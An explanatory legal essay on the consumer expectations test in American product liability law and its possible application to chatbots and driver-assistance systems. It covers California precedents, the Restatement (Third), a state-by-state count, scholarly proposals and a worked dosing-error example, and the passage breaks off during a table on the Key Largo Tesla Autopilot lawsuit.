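# The consumer expectations test in product liability for AI systems

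## Where the test comes from and how it lost ground

The consumer expectations test is a rule in American law under which a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Courts adopted the test in the 1960s, and for a time it was the standard for defective products in most of the United States. Many states have since dropped or limited it, at least in disputes about product design. They have turned instead to the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Which test applies is now an open question for makers of driver-assistance systems and chatbots, and the answer determines what an injured person must prove and what evidence the company may offer in reply.

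Both tests belong to strict products liability, under which a maker or seller is liable for harm from a defective product even without proof of carelessness. The main question is therefore whether the product was defective. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit depart from its intended design, such as the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, such as an earthmover's lack of rear-view mirrors, and is present in every unit. Courts also treat a product as defective if it lacks adequate warnings or instructions. Jurors can recognize a manufacturing defect by comparing the broken unit with the maker's plans. That comparison doesn't reveal a design defect, because the plans contain the same flaw. Most of the dispute over consumer expectations stems from this problem.

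### A rule written for whiskey and butter

Before the 1960s, an injured consumer had two main routes to compensation, negligence and breach of warranty. *Unmasking the Test for Design Defect* (Birnbaum, 1980) describes the obstacles to each. To win in negligence, the consumer had to show that the manufacturer had been careless, usually with little idea of what went on in the factory. A warranty claim needed no proof of carelessness, but it came from contract law, so for a long time only someone who had bought directly from the seller could bring one, and a buyer who gave notice too late lost the claim.

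The Supreme Court of California removed both sets of obstacles in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. A piece of wood had flown out of a home power tool called a Shopsmith and injured the man using it, and the court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone. Birnbaum gives the two usual justifications. Manufacturers are in the best position to control the risk, and they can spread the cost of an injury through insurance and prices, while the same cost might ruin the victim. The court did not explain what a defect is.

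The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, offered an answer two years later in its Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). Restatements summarize American common law, and courts may adopt them but need not follow them. Section 402A makes a seller strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. An official note to the section, comment i, defines "unreasonably dangerous" and is the source of the original consumer expectations test. Under that test, the product must be more dangerous than "would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer", meaning a buyer who knows what people in the community generally know about it.

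The test's first purpose was to limit liability. Comment i, which InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints, explains it mostly with examples of food and drink. Sugar is deadly to diabetics, but it is not defective because everyone knows that. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes some people drunk, but whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil is. Butter is not unreasonably dangerous just because it may clog arteries, but butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil is. William Prosser, the scholar who led the drafting, wanted to make sure that a company selling butter, drugs, whiskey or cars would not have to pay for all the harm those products cause.

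Each of these pairs contrasts a good batch with a bad one. The bad batches have manufacturing defects, and consumers have firm expectations about those. Nobody expects fish oil in butter, for example. The examples give a jury almost no help with a product that was made exactly as intended. Almost every state nonetheless adopted section 402A within a few years, as Clune recounts in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024), and applied it to defects of every kind.

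### California turns the ceiling into a floor

The Supreme Court of California objected to comment i early, in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp* (1972). A bakery salesman's delivery truck went into a ditch after a collision, and the metal hasp holding the bread trays in place behind his seat broke. The trays slid forward, struck him in the back and threw him through the windshield. His expert testified that the metal was full of holes and cracks. The jury awarded $45,000, and the seller appealed, arguing that the judge should have required jurors to find that the defect was also "unreasonably dangerous".

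The court refused to add that element. It reasoned that jurors might read section 402A as requiring an injured person to prove a defect and then separately prove unreasonable danger, which "rings of negligence". Comment i also limited recovery, because a maker was not liable for a danger that ordinary consumers already expected. If buyers of the Shopsmith had known that it might lose its grip on the wood, a later user injured the way Greenman was would have gone uncompensated.

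*Cronin* left trial judges unsure what definition of "defect", if any, they could give to jurors. The Supreme Court of California supplied one for design defects six years later, in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). The case arose from an accident on a building site in Santa Cruz. Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a forklift-like machine weighing about 17,000 pounds. He had received little instruction, and the ground sloped sharply in several directions. As he raised lumber toward the second story, co-workers saw the load begin to tip and shouted to him to jump. He jumped, and falling lumber hit him.

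Barker's experts testified that the loader should have had outriggers (arms that reach the ground and steady the machine), a roll bar, seat belts, a better-placed leveling lever and a "park" position. The defense experts replied that no competing loader of similar height had outriggers, that a seat belt would slow an operator who needed to get out fast, and that Barker had used the loader on unsuitable terrain. The trial judge told the jurors that liability required a design "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the defendants, ten to two.

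The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment and set out two alternative ways to prove a design defect:

- **Consumer expectations test.** The plaintiff proves that the product was less safe than "an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
- **Risk-benefit test** (California's name for the risk-utility test). The plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury. The maker then loses unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

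When jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits, they may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer. They may use hindsight. A maker that took every reasonable precaution can still lose, because liability depends on the condition of the product rather than the maker's conduct.

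Consumer expectations thus became a minimum. A product that falls below them is defective, but one that meets them may still be defective. As an example, the court cited one of its earlier cases, about a power mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see. It also adopted the torts scholar John Wade's argument that in many situations the consumer "would have no idea how safe the product could be made". Under comment i, a consumer who did not know what to expect would recover nothing, because the product could not fall short of their expectations.

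The court's bolder step was to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. It reasoned that the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer", and that strict liability exists to spare injured people such problems of proof. The manufacturer must therefore persuade the jury, not just produce some evidence. Under the consumer expectations test, the burden stays with the plaintiff but is often light, because the plaintiff can frequently rely on circumstantial evidence, even where the accident makes it impossible to identify the exact flaw.

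The Supreme Court of California's *Campbell v. General Motors Corp* (1982) shows how light the burden can be. Florence Campbell was riding a San Francisco city bus in the first forward-facing single seat. Passengers in the seats behind hers had a metal grab bar on the back of the seat in front of them, but she had none. When the bus turned a corner sharply while gaining speed, she reached out with both arms, found nothing to hold, and landed on the floor on the far side of the bus. Her evidence on the design was her own testimony and some photographs. The trial judge thought that was too little and dismissed the case.

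The court disagreed. Riding a bus is a matter of common experience, so jurors could look at the photographs and decide whether the seat was as safe as people expect. For such a product, it is generally enough to show how the plaintiff was using it, how the injury happened, and which product features bear on safety. Jurors apply the expectations of a hypothetical reasonable consumer rather than Campbell's own. Campbell needed no expert, and the court doubted that anyone could qualify as an expert on what ordinary consumers expect.

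### *Soule* and the limits of everyday experience

A bus seat is an easy case, but California's lower courts disagreed about harder ones. One court allowed the consumer expectations test after a dockboard, a spring-loaded plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart and injured a worker. It said a juror who had never heard of dockboards might still think, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." Other courts doubted that ordinary people had any expectations about the safety design of a commercial cotton picker or a small industrial loader.

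The Supreme Court of California settled the matter for the state in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). In January 1984 Terri Soule was driving her Camaro on a damp road when an oncoming Datsun skidded into it near the left front wheel. Estimates of the closing speed ran from 30 to 70 miles per hour. The impact tore loose the bracket that attached the wheel assembly to the frame. The wheel collapsed backward and inward, crumpling the floor under the pedals. Both of Soule's ankles broke, and a surgeon later had to fuse the left one.

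Soule blamed a weak weld, which would be a manufacturing defect, and the design of the bracket and frame, which did nothing to stop the wheel once the bracket gave way. Her experts cited the Ford Mustang's design as safer. General Motors' experts argued that the crash would have broken her ankles whatever the design. The trial judge let the jury use either of the *Barker* tests. The jury found a defect, without specifying which, and awarded $1.65 million.

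On appeal, General Motors asked the court to abolish the consumer expectations test. The court declined, but limited the test to cases where the everyday experience of the product's users permits the inference that the design fell below "legitimate, commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions". In those cases, the plaintiff needs no further proof of defect, and the manufacturer may not use expert evidence to argue that the design was a sensible compromise. In other cases, the judge must instruct the jury on risks and benefits alone.

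A footnote gives three examples. People expect that a car will not explode while idling at a stoplight, that its steering or brakes will not suddenly fail as it leaves the dealership, and that it will not roll over and catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. All three involve complicated machinery, and it might take an engineer to explain any of them fully, but the test still applies because people can tell that something is wrong without the explanation. For the same reason, the court rejected General Motors' proposal to exclude every complex product and every dispute over crash safety from the test, which depends on how the product failed.

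The court also barred expert witnesses from telling jurors what an ordinary consumer would or should expect when the product's minimum safety is within common knowledge. Such testimony would take over the jury's job and let a plaintiff bring a technical case under the wrong test, with an expert supplying expectations that no real consumer holds. Experts may still testify about what caused an injury. If only a specialized group uses the product and its expectations are beyond jurors' experience, an expert may also be able to report what those users actually expect.

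Soule's design claim belonged under the risk-benefit test by these rules. It depended on how obscure components behaved in a particular collision at a disputed speed and angle, and no ordinary driver expects a car's frame to stay intact in every accident. The trial judge had been wrong to mention consumer expectations, but the Supreme Court of California let the verdict stand because the mistake had almost certainly not affected it. Both sides had tried the case as a technical debate between experts. Soule's lawyer had mentioned the consumer expectations test only in passing, none of her witnesses had claimed that the Camaro failed it, and the jury had sent no question suggesting that it was considering the test. Soule therefore kept her $1.65 million, even though the decision narrowed the test in California. The court also left the burden of proof under the risk-benefit test with the manufacturer,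 which must show that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers but not that the design was the safest possible.

Later decisions suggest that *Soule* left more room for the test than manufacturers had hoped. In the California Court of Appeal's *Demara v. The Raymond Corporation* (2017), a forklift turning in reverse had crushed the foot of a truck driver walking through a warehouse. The trial judge ruled out the consumer expectations test because the forklift was complex industrial equipment. The Court of Appeal reversed, reasoning that jurors needed no engineering knowledge to assess an exposed wheel and a warning light that nearby pedestrians could not see. The relevant expectations, it said, included those of people on foot in the warehouse. The court relied in part on a 2002 decision about an airbag that failed to inflate in a head-on crash. The manufacturer in that case had also argued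 that the technology was beyond ordinary consumers' understanding, but the court left a jury free to find that drivers have a minimum expectation about airbags.

### The Restatement (Third) and the division among the states

The American Law Institute meanwhile changed its position. It approved a new Restatement on products liability in May 1997, according to *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997). James Henderson was one of the new Restatement's two drafters. The volume came out in 1998, and the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* page describes it as superseding section 402A.

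The new text has a separate rule for each kind of defect. Liability for manufacturing defects remains strict, even if "all possible care" was taken. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it makes the product "not reasonably safe". Consumer expectations are no longer an independent test of design defects, only one factor in judging whether the alternative was reasonable and whether omitting it made the product unsafe.

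This is a risk-utility test, but a harder one for plaintiffs than California's. Section 2(b) requires the injured person to show a better design, whereas California requires the maker to justify its own. Section 2(b) also covers only foreseeable risks, while California jurors may use hindsight. The difference matters less when the plaintiff can point to an existing design. Florence Campbell could have pointed to the grab bars elsewhere on the same bus, and Terri Soule did point to the Mustang. A plaintiff with no such comparison must pay experts to work out an alternative design. Plaintiffs generally have to show a better design even when they argue that a whole category of product is too dangerous to sell. The drafters mention alcohol, firearms and above-ground swimming pools, and they mostly leave it to legislatures and agencies to decide whether to ban such products.

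Several state courts declined to adopt the Restatement (Third). Pennsylvania's supreme court did so in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), though it acknowledged some influence from the Restatement. The Florida Supreme Court refused more pointedly in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), an asbestos case in which an intermediate appeal court had applied the Restatement (Third). It threw out that decision and disapproved both replacing consumer expectations with risk-utility and requiring a reasonable alternative design. According to the National Law Review's *Florida Supreme Court Embraces Consumer Expectation Test*, the court relied on its own 1976 precedent on strict liability, *West v. Caterpillar Tractor*.

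Even in Florida, the law has since become less clear. Faegre Drinker (2020), a law firm, reports that another Florida appeal court upheld a jury instruction on risk-utility alone in a case about a complex medical device. That court read *Aubin* as rejecting only the "categorical adoption" of the Restatement (Third). An intermediate court cannot overrule the state's supreme court, so Clune is wrong to describe the decision as overruling *Aubin* on this point. A safer reading is that *Aubin* stands, but at least one appeal court has found an exception to it for complex products.

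The fullest recent count is also Clune's, from 2024, and covers the fifty states and the District of Columbia. Clune argues for keeping the consumer expectations test, but by this count about half the states have abolished or restricted it.

| Rule for design defects | Number | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations alone | 7 | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont |
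| Consumer expectations, but the plaintiff must also show a reasonable alternative design | 6 | Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota, Utah, Virginia, Wyoming |
| Consumer expectations, with risk-utility evidence where everyday knowledge runs out | 2 | Connecticut, Oregon |
| Both tests open to the plaintiff | 7 | Alaska, Hawaii, New York, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Washington |
| The *Soule* rule: risk-utility alone where the facts are too complex for lay jurors | 4 | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida |
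| Test depends on the nature of the defect | 2 | Maryland, New Jersey |
| Risk-utility, and the plaintiff must show a reasonable alternative design | 17 | Alabama, District of Columbia, Georgia, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, North Carolina (except for firearms), Ohio, South Carolina, Texas, West Virginia, Wisconsin |
| Risk-utility without that requirement, or a standard that works much like it | 4 | Delaware, Montana, New Hampshire, New Mexico |
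| No fixed test | 2 | Illinois, Missouri |

Only seven states keep the test in its original form, but on this grouping juries can still decide at least some design cases by consumer expectations in 28 of the 51 jurisdictions. The Restatement (Third) did not cause all of the losses. The decisions that Clune cites for Minnesota, Maine and Georgia date from 1984, 1988 and 1994, before the Institute adopted it, while those for Iowa and South Carolina came in 2002 and 2010. In 1994 the Supreme Court of California listed Ohio among the states that shared California's two-test approach, but Ohio now has a statute that requires proof of an alternative design.

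As a result, the same injury can lead to quite different lawsuits in different states. In Texas, injured people must put forward a safer design. In Nebraska, they need only show that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In California, much depends on how the product failed, and if the failure is too technical to judge from everyday experience, the maker has to defend its design.

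## The arguments for and against using the test on AI

The main argument for the consumer expectations test is that an AI system's failure may be enough to show a defect, so the injured person may not have to prove what is wrong inside the model. An engineer can usually explain why a car frame or a forklift failed, but AI developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, because they do not write its behavior line by line. An automated process of trial and error finds the numbers that determine the behavior (the model's weights), which Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as "discovered rather than designed". *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms, but acknowledges that it is hard to prove a "black box" of billions or trillions of numbers defective. Mark Geistfeld writes in *Insurability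 and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars have concluded such proof will ordinarily be infeasible.

### When the accident is the evidence

The most useful precedent is *Akers v. Kelley Co* (1985), from the Court of Appeals of California. In 1980 a forklift blade struck the edge of a dockboard. Almost four hours later the dockboard flew apart, and part of its mechanism hit Stephen Akers, the loading dock's supervisor, in the head and caused permanent brain damage. The manufacturer argued that nobody has expectations about a dockboard that a forklift has already broken, and that the jury should have weighed risks and benefits. The court upheld an award of $3.5 million under the consumer expectations test alone. It reasoned that some accidents are so bizarre that jurors can recognize a failure without knowing anything about the machine.

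Akers still needed experts to prove causation. They testified that the dockboard had defects when it left the factory and that its designer should have foreseen forklift impacts. The manufacturer also had a weak defense of its design. It offered little evidence of benefits to weigh against the danger, and a safer spring and bolt would have cost a dollar or two. *Akers* therefore doesn't show how the test would work against a manufacturer with a serious engineering defense.

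In *Soule*, the Supreme Court of California described *Akers* without expressly approving or overruling it. The *Akers* court had refused to limit the test to products or accidents within common experience, but *Soule* limited it to cases that everyday experience can decide. That refusal is now hard to rely on. The *Akers* reasoning about bizarre accidents probably still holds, since *Soule*'s example of a car exploding at a stoplight is such an accident.

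Suppose that a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. On this reasoning, the family would have to prove what the chatbot wrote and that the messages contributed to the death, but not which step in training made such messages likely. Causation could still be difficult to prove, particularly if the user was already ill.

Clune makes the broader argument that manufacturers often hold the evidence needed to prove negligence, while injured people can more easily show that a product fell short of expectations. Clune thinks that critics attack a caricature of the test, since the courts that kept it have made it more specific and jurors can handle complicated designs. Clune proposes keeping it alongside the risk-utility test so that plaintiffs have both.

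The argument about evidence is stronger for AI than for machinery. Florence Campbell could photograph the bus seat, but a chatbot's weights and test results are on the developer's computers. Even a plaintiff who obtains them needs someone to interpret them. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent groups that test models, and that these groups depend on the companies for access. Few of these groups may want to testify against the companies.

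### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who is drafting the American Law Institute's work on civil liability for AI, also defends the test. He argued in July 2026 that AI developers could face too much liability if courts abandoned consumer expectations, whereas Clune worries that injured people will lose cases they should win.

Geistfeld attributes the problem to the Restatement (Third)'s definition of a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. This definition works well enough for an airbag. The maker intends it to inflate in response to certain physical triggers, so if it does and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But developers usually define AI safeguards by the result they want, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful message is then a departure from the developer's intent,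 and the developer is strictly liable however good the safeguard was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalizes companies for adding safeguards that reduce harm.

Geistfeld's solution is to define a malfunction by performance. The jury would decide whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect. People who have received an adequate warning don't expect a safeguard to remove all risk, so a single failure would not automatically be a malfunction. He argues that this was also the original meaning of section 402A, which he traces to a form of warranty in tort law.

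The perfection tax arises only if courts treat a developer's goal for a product as the product's specification. A developer whose tests show that a filter stops 99.9 percent of harmful messages could say that it intended to release a filter with that error rate. A harmful message that the filter missed would then be consistent with the design, and much of the tax would disappear even if courts did not use the consumer expectations test.

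### General Motors' objections, applied to AI

General Motors raised five objections to the test in *Soule*, and the Supreme Court of California answered them together. The court held that ordinary consumers do have legitimate expectations about minimum safety, and that the main concerns are resolved once judges limit the test to failures those consumers can recognize. This answer addresses some of the objections better than others.

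Two of General Motors' arguments were about vagueness. The company said that the test defies definition and that it depends on consumers' unstable and often unreasonable opinions rather than on the condition of the product. The court's limits help address these objections, because only reasonable and widely shared expectations count.

In *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, Masterman and Viscusi (2020) raise a more basic objection, that almost any injury is contrary to expectations because few people foresee that a product will injure them. This leaves unclear how far a product must fall short of expectations to count as defective. They also consider the test a poor fit for complex products and for markets in which consumers differ. Courts spend heavily on finding out what buyers believed about a risk, even when they had no definite belief. All these objections apply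 to a general-purpose AI assistant, which a nurse and a child may use for quite different things.

Their narrower replacement would make a maker liable if people expected a product or component to reduce a particular risk and it increased that risk instead. An airbag that explodes when there has been no crash fails this test. Cigarettes that cause cancer pass it, because smokers don't generally believe that smoking protects them from cancer. The risk-utility test would apply to everything else. An automatic braking system that accelerated toward a pedestrian would clearly fail the new test. A content filter that stops most harmful messages and misses a few has still reduced the risk, so a claim about the ones it missed would probably go to risk-utility, which would also avoid the perfection tax.

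Masterman and Viscusi support the proposal with an experiment. Participants first chose among products that might be defective, including some with possible defects that would make them do the opposite of their job. They then decided how to punish firms whose products had such defects. Participants tolerated both kinds of risk when they knew about them in advance, but once someone had been hurt, they wanted substantially heavier punishment for firms whose products had done the opposite of their job. The result is good evidence that people hold specific expectations and care when a product violates them, but weaker evidence that judges could sort real AI failures into the right category.

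General Motors' third objection was that ordinary people know little about how safe a complex product can or should be. This objection may be stronger for AI. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may change the model from one week to the next, so users may have no settled expectations for it to violate. The court in *Soule* replied that such ignorance is usually partial. It agreed that drivers have "no idea" how a car should perform in every foreseeable situation, but said they still expect the brakes to work as they leave the dealership. Similarly, people who cannot predict a chatbot's wording may still expect it not to encourage suicide. They are much less likely to have an expectation about how reliably it should identify a rare side effect of a drug.

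California's procedure allows for this difference. Under *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the state's standard jury instruction on the test, the judge first decides whether the test applies to the product. In a doubtful case, the judge may let the jurors decide whether an ordinary consumer can form reasonable minimum safety expectations about the product.

General Motors' last two objections were that jurors would focus on one accident and one injured person and forget the competing needs of the product's other users, and that they would not balance risks against benefits. The court's answer to these objections is its least satisfying. It sent most disputes about trade-offs to the risk-benefit test, but it also excluded the maker's expert evidence on trade-offs from cases under the expectations test. That is reasonable for a car that explodes at a stoplight, since no plausible benefit could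 justify the danger. But a setting that prevents an AI assistant from giving one dangerous answer may also block thousands of useful ones, and a jury applying the expectations test would not hear expert evidence about those.

Excluding this evidence may also give companies less reason to test their products and reveal what they find. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, supports applying products liability to AI partly because lawsuits push companies to do both. Courts need that information for the risk-utility test, but have less use for it when the failure alone proves the defect. Sharkey also considers consumer expectations harder to justify as a test for design defects than for manufacturing defects.

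### How publicity and warnings change expectations

Consumers' expectations of a product come partly from its maker. If a company advertises its assistant as a substitute for a doctor, it is fair for jurors to hold it to that claim, and plaintiffs in driver-assistance cases have used Tesla's publicity in a similar way. It is less fair to hold a cautious company to expectations that its competitors or the press created. The test could do this because it relies on what ordinary consumers expect, and they may not distinguish between brands.

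Consumers' expectations can also fall, as two earlier California cases described in *Soule* show. In one, a woman became seriously ill in 1980 from toxic shock syndrome, which she blamed on tampons. The appeal court held that she had every right to expect that using them would not cause such an illness, because the public did not yet generally know of the danger. The same claim would have been harder to win after years of warnings. In the other case, a woman testified that she had expected her breast implants to last a lifetime without leaking. Her surgeon and another expert testified that failures were to be expected, and the court upheld a finding that she had not proved a defect under the test.

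This is a serious problem for AI, because people already know that chatbots make things up. If each failure lowers expectations, an unreliable product could become harder to challenge the longer it stays on the market. A line under each answer saying that the assistant can make mistakes might lower expectations too. California's risk-benefit test guards against this, but seven states use the consumer expectations test alone.

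Geistfeld's earlier work offers a possible answer. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Gregory Keating explains that Geistfeld would ask what a well-informed consumer would expect when actual consumers don't know how safe a product could be. Some well-informed people accept the obvious danger of a motorcycle, but a well-informed buyer would not accept a car without airbags, even if buyers once did because nothing safer was available. Under this approach, a general notice about mistakes would not excuse a chatbot that lacked a cheap and effective check on drug doses. Geistfeld reports in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (2025) that most courts have built risk-utility into consumer expectations in a similar way, although Clune lists only Connecticut and Oregon as having a rule of that type.

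This answer has two difficulties. First, Keating argues that well-informed people may disagree about how much safety they want, in which case the standard reproduces the disagreement it was supposed to settle. Some users of an AI assistant would gladly accept more refusals for more safety, and others would not. The second difficulty is specific to California. Terri Soule asked the Supreme Court of California to adopt the expectations of a fully informed consumer, and it declined, saying that the risk-benefit test serves that purpose better.

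### Ramakrishnan's alternative

Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence. Products liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so it would not apply to a developer whose unreleased model harms an outsider. It also focuses on a product's design when the real failing may be inadequate testing or monitoring. Another problem with the consumer expectations test is that the victim may not be a consumer. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertilizer maker by people injured when someone turned the fertilizer into a weapon, because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. California's *Demara* decision, which counted the expectations of people on foot near a forklift, shows that courts can avoid that result.

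Negligence brings back the problem of proof, because the injured person must show that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule. A case would reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if done by a human, or if it violated a clear safety expectation held by its user or others. The rule would cover a model that validated a user's plainly delusional belief that a relative was plotting murder.

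The malfunction rule gives consumer expectations a role within negligence. Violating those expectations makes a product defective under the consumer expectations test, but under the malfunction rule it only allows the jury to infer carelessness, and the developer can respond with evidence of its testing and precautions. Ramakrishnan is also open to a narrow form of strict liability for the most egregious behavior.

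### A worked example

The choice of liability rule can affect both how many people an AI system injures and how many harmless questions it refuses. In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant answers 10 million questions about medicines each year. One answer in 100,000 is dangerously wrong, and one in ten of those causes a serious injury. That makes 100 dangerous answers and 10 serious injuries a year. A stricter filter would cut the rate to one in 500,000, or 20 dangerous answers a year, but it would also refuse another 200,000 harmless questions. It would prevent eight serious injuries a year, with 25,000 more refusals for each injury prevented.

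If jurors value each serious injury at $1 million, the stricter filter is worth $8 million a year, and it is the better design unless a refusal costs users more than $40 on average. Refusals might harm users, since some will go without advice they needed.

Dana asks an AI assistant what to do about a missed dose. It confidently tells her to take four times the safe amount, and she ends up in the hospital. A notice on the screen says the assistant can make mistakes. In this example, the court treats the assistant as a product, although the law on that question is unsettled.

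| Rule | What Dana must prove | What the maker can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations test | The answer injured her in foreseeable use, and the assistant was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | Argue that users expect such mistakes, but not that a stricter filter would refuse too much | Dana probably wins if the judge allows the test |
| California's risk-benefit test | The design was a substantial factor in her injury | Must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks | Dana wins unless the maker proves that the extra refusals would cost more than $8 million a year |
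| Restatement (Third) | A stricter filter was feasible, would have prevented her injury and was the better design overall | Can win by pointing to gaps in her proof | Dana loses unless she proves that the extra refusals would cost less than $8 million a year |

The expectations test depends less on the error rate than on the kind of error. Users may expect occasional mistakes but not a fourfold overdose. If the assistant had missed a rare interaction between two drugs, jurors could not judge the error from everyday experience, and a judge following *Soule* would allow only the risk-benefit test. Geistfeld's approach would give more weight to the warning, and a notice that specifically mentioned dangerous dosing errors would help the maker more than the general one did.

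The other two rules involve the same calculation but assign the burden of proof differently. If the evidence about the harm from refusals is evenly balanced, Dana wins in California and loses under the Restatement (Third). She would also need the maker's own data, and probably an expert, to show what the stricter filter would do. She would have to prove causation as well. The filter would stop 80 of every 100 dangerous answers, so it would more likely than not have stopped the one she received. If it stopped only 40, she would need further evidence, such as a test of the filter on her own conversation.

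Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the record of the conversation would probably be enough to get Dana's negligence claim to a jury. The maker could then try to show that it had tested the assistant carefully and had good reasons for choosing its filter.

### Where the positions part

Clune, Geistfeld, Masterman and Viscusi, and Ramakrishnan all give legal weight to some consumer expectations, but they disagree about how many failures those expectations cover. General Motors, by contrast, came close to denying that consumers have any legitimate expectations about minimum safety. The case for the test is strongest when an assistant does something that almost nobody would tolerate, such as encouraging suicide. It is weak when the complaint is about an error rate, because ordinary users have no basis for judging whether one dangerous answer in 100,000 is too many.

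They also differ over what may shape expectations. Geistfeld's answer to the perfection tax requires warnings to count in setting what consumers expect, but if courts gave full effect to general disclaimers, makers could set their own standard. Asking what a well-informed user would accept avoids that problem but brings back much of the risk-utility analysis that the test was supposed to spare injured people.

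The remaining disagreement is about who, if anyone, must prove that a safer design existed. By Clune's count, the injured person must prove this in 23 of 51 jurisdictions. In AI cases, this puts the burden of proof on the side with less access to the model and its test results.

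## How the test has fared in driver-assistance and chatbot lawsuits

Long before cars could steer themselves, California judges disagreed about whether ordinary people have expectations about the airbag, an automatic safety device.

In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (Gilbert, 1999), the California Court of Appeal upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the jury apply the consumer expectations test to an airbag. Norma Pruitt's airbag inflated in a 1995 collision, and she suffered three fractures in her lower jaw, which was already fragile. The judge let the jury weigh the airbag's risks and benefits instead, and General Motors won. The appeals court reasoned that airbags rarely inflate, so jurors don't know how safe they should be, and noted that Pruitt's own expert had testified that designing them involves complex trade-offs. Justice Gilbert would still allow the test for an airbag that inflates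 for no apparent reason at 65 miles per hour.

Another panel of the same court had taken the opposite view in *Bresnahan v. Chrysler Corp* (Fukuto, 1995). Mary Bresnahan had rear-ended another car at low speed, and her airbag threw her left arm against the windshield and its pillar, fracturing her elbow. Chrysler argued that airbags were too new for consumers to judge. The court replied that consumers could form minimum expectations of a "highly publicized and by now commonplace product", even if few had seen one inflate.

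The *Pruitt* court dismissed this as dicta (remarks unnecessary to a court's decision, which do not bind later courts) because Bresnahan had already won her appeal under the risk-benefit test. That label is debatable, because the *Bresnahan* opinion expressly directs the trial judge to let her use the consumer expectations test. A later panel also left the test available in *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), the airbag decision that the *Demara* court relied on.

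The most recent California decision went against the injured person. In December 2018, Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her four-day-old Tesla Model X while she prepared to change her two-year-old son's diaper. The boy climbed in, shifted into drive and pressed the accelerator, and the car pinned Harcourt against a wall. The Model X had no start button, so with the fob inside, a person could move the car using only the pedals and the gear lever. Harcourt relied on the consumer expectations test alone, arguing that nobody expects a two-year-old to be able to start a car and drive it.

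In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), the California Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's decision to end the case before it reached the jury. The court identified two situations in which the Supreme Court of California has recognized minimum expectations. One involves a common safety device in a common situation, such as the grab bar missing from Florence Campbell's bus seat. The other is an extreme failure, such as a car exploding at a stoplight. Harcourt's accident fit neither. The trial judge had said that Harcourt "may be right" that the car was defective, but Harcourt had given up the risk-benefit test, under which Tesla might have had to justify leaving out the start button.

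### The crash in Key Largo

Plaintiffs in driver-assistance cases have a better chance in Florida, whose supreme court kept the consumer expectations test in *Aubin*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S at night on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. He was using Autopilot, a set of Tesla features that keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62.

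McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-shaped intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn McGee about them or apply the emergency brakes.

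Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla. Their experts were Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. The experts focused on three alleged design defects.

| Alleged defect | The plaintiffs' evidence | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot outside its operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which it is designed to work | The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads. Tesla could have blocked it elsewhere, as General Motors did with its own system | Industry guidance left that choice to the driver, and General Motors' system was for hands-free driving, which needs more safeguards |
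| Weak driver monitoring | The car measured force on the steering wheel, not where the driver was looking. It had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, and he often restored it by parking briefly | A maker need not prevent every misuse, and the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel before the crash |
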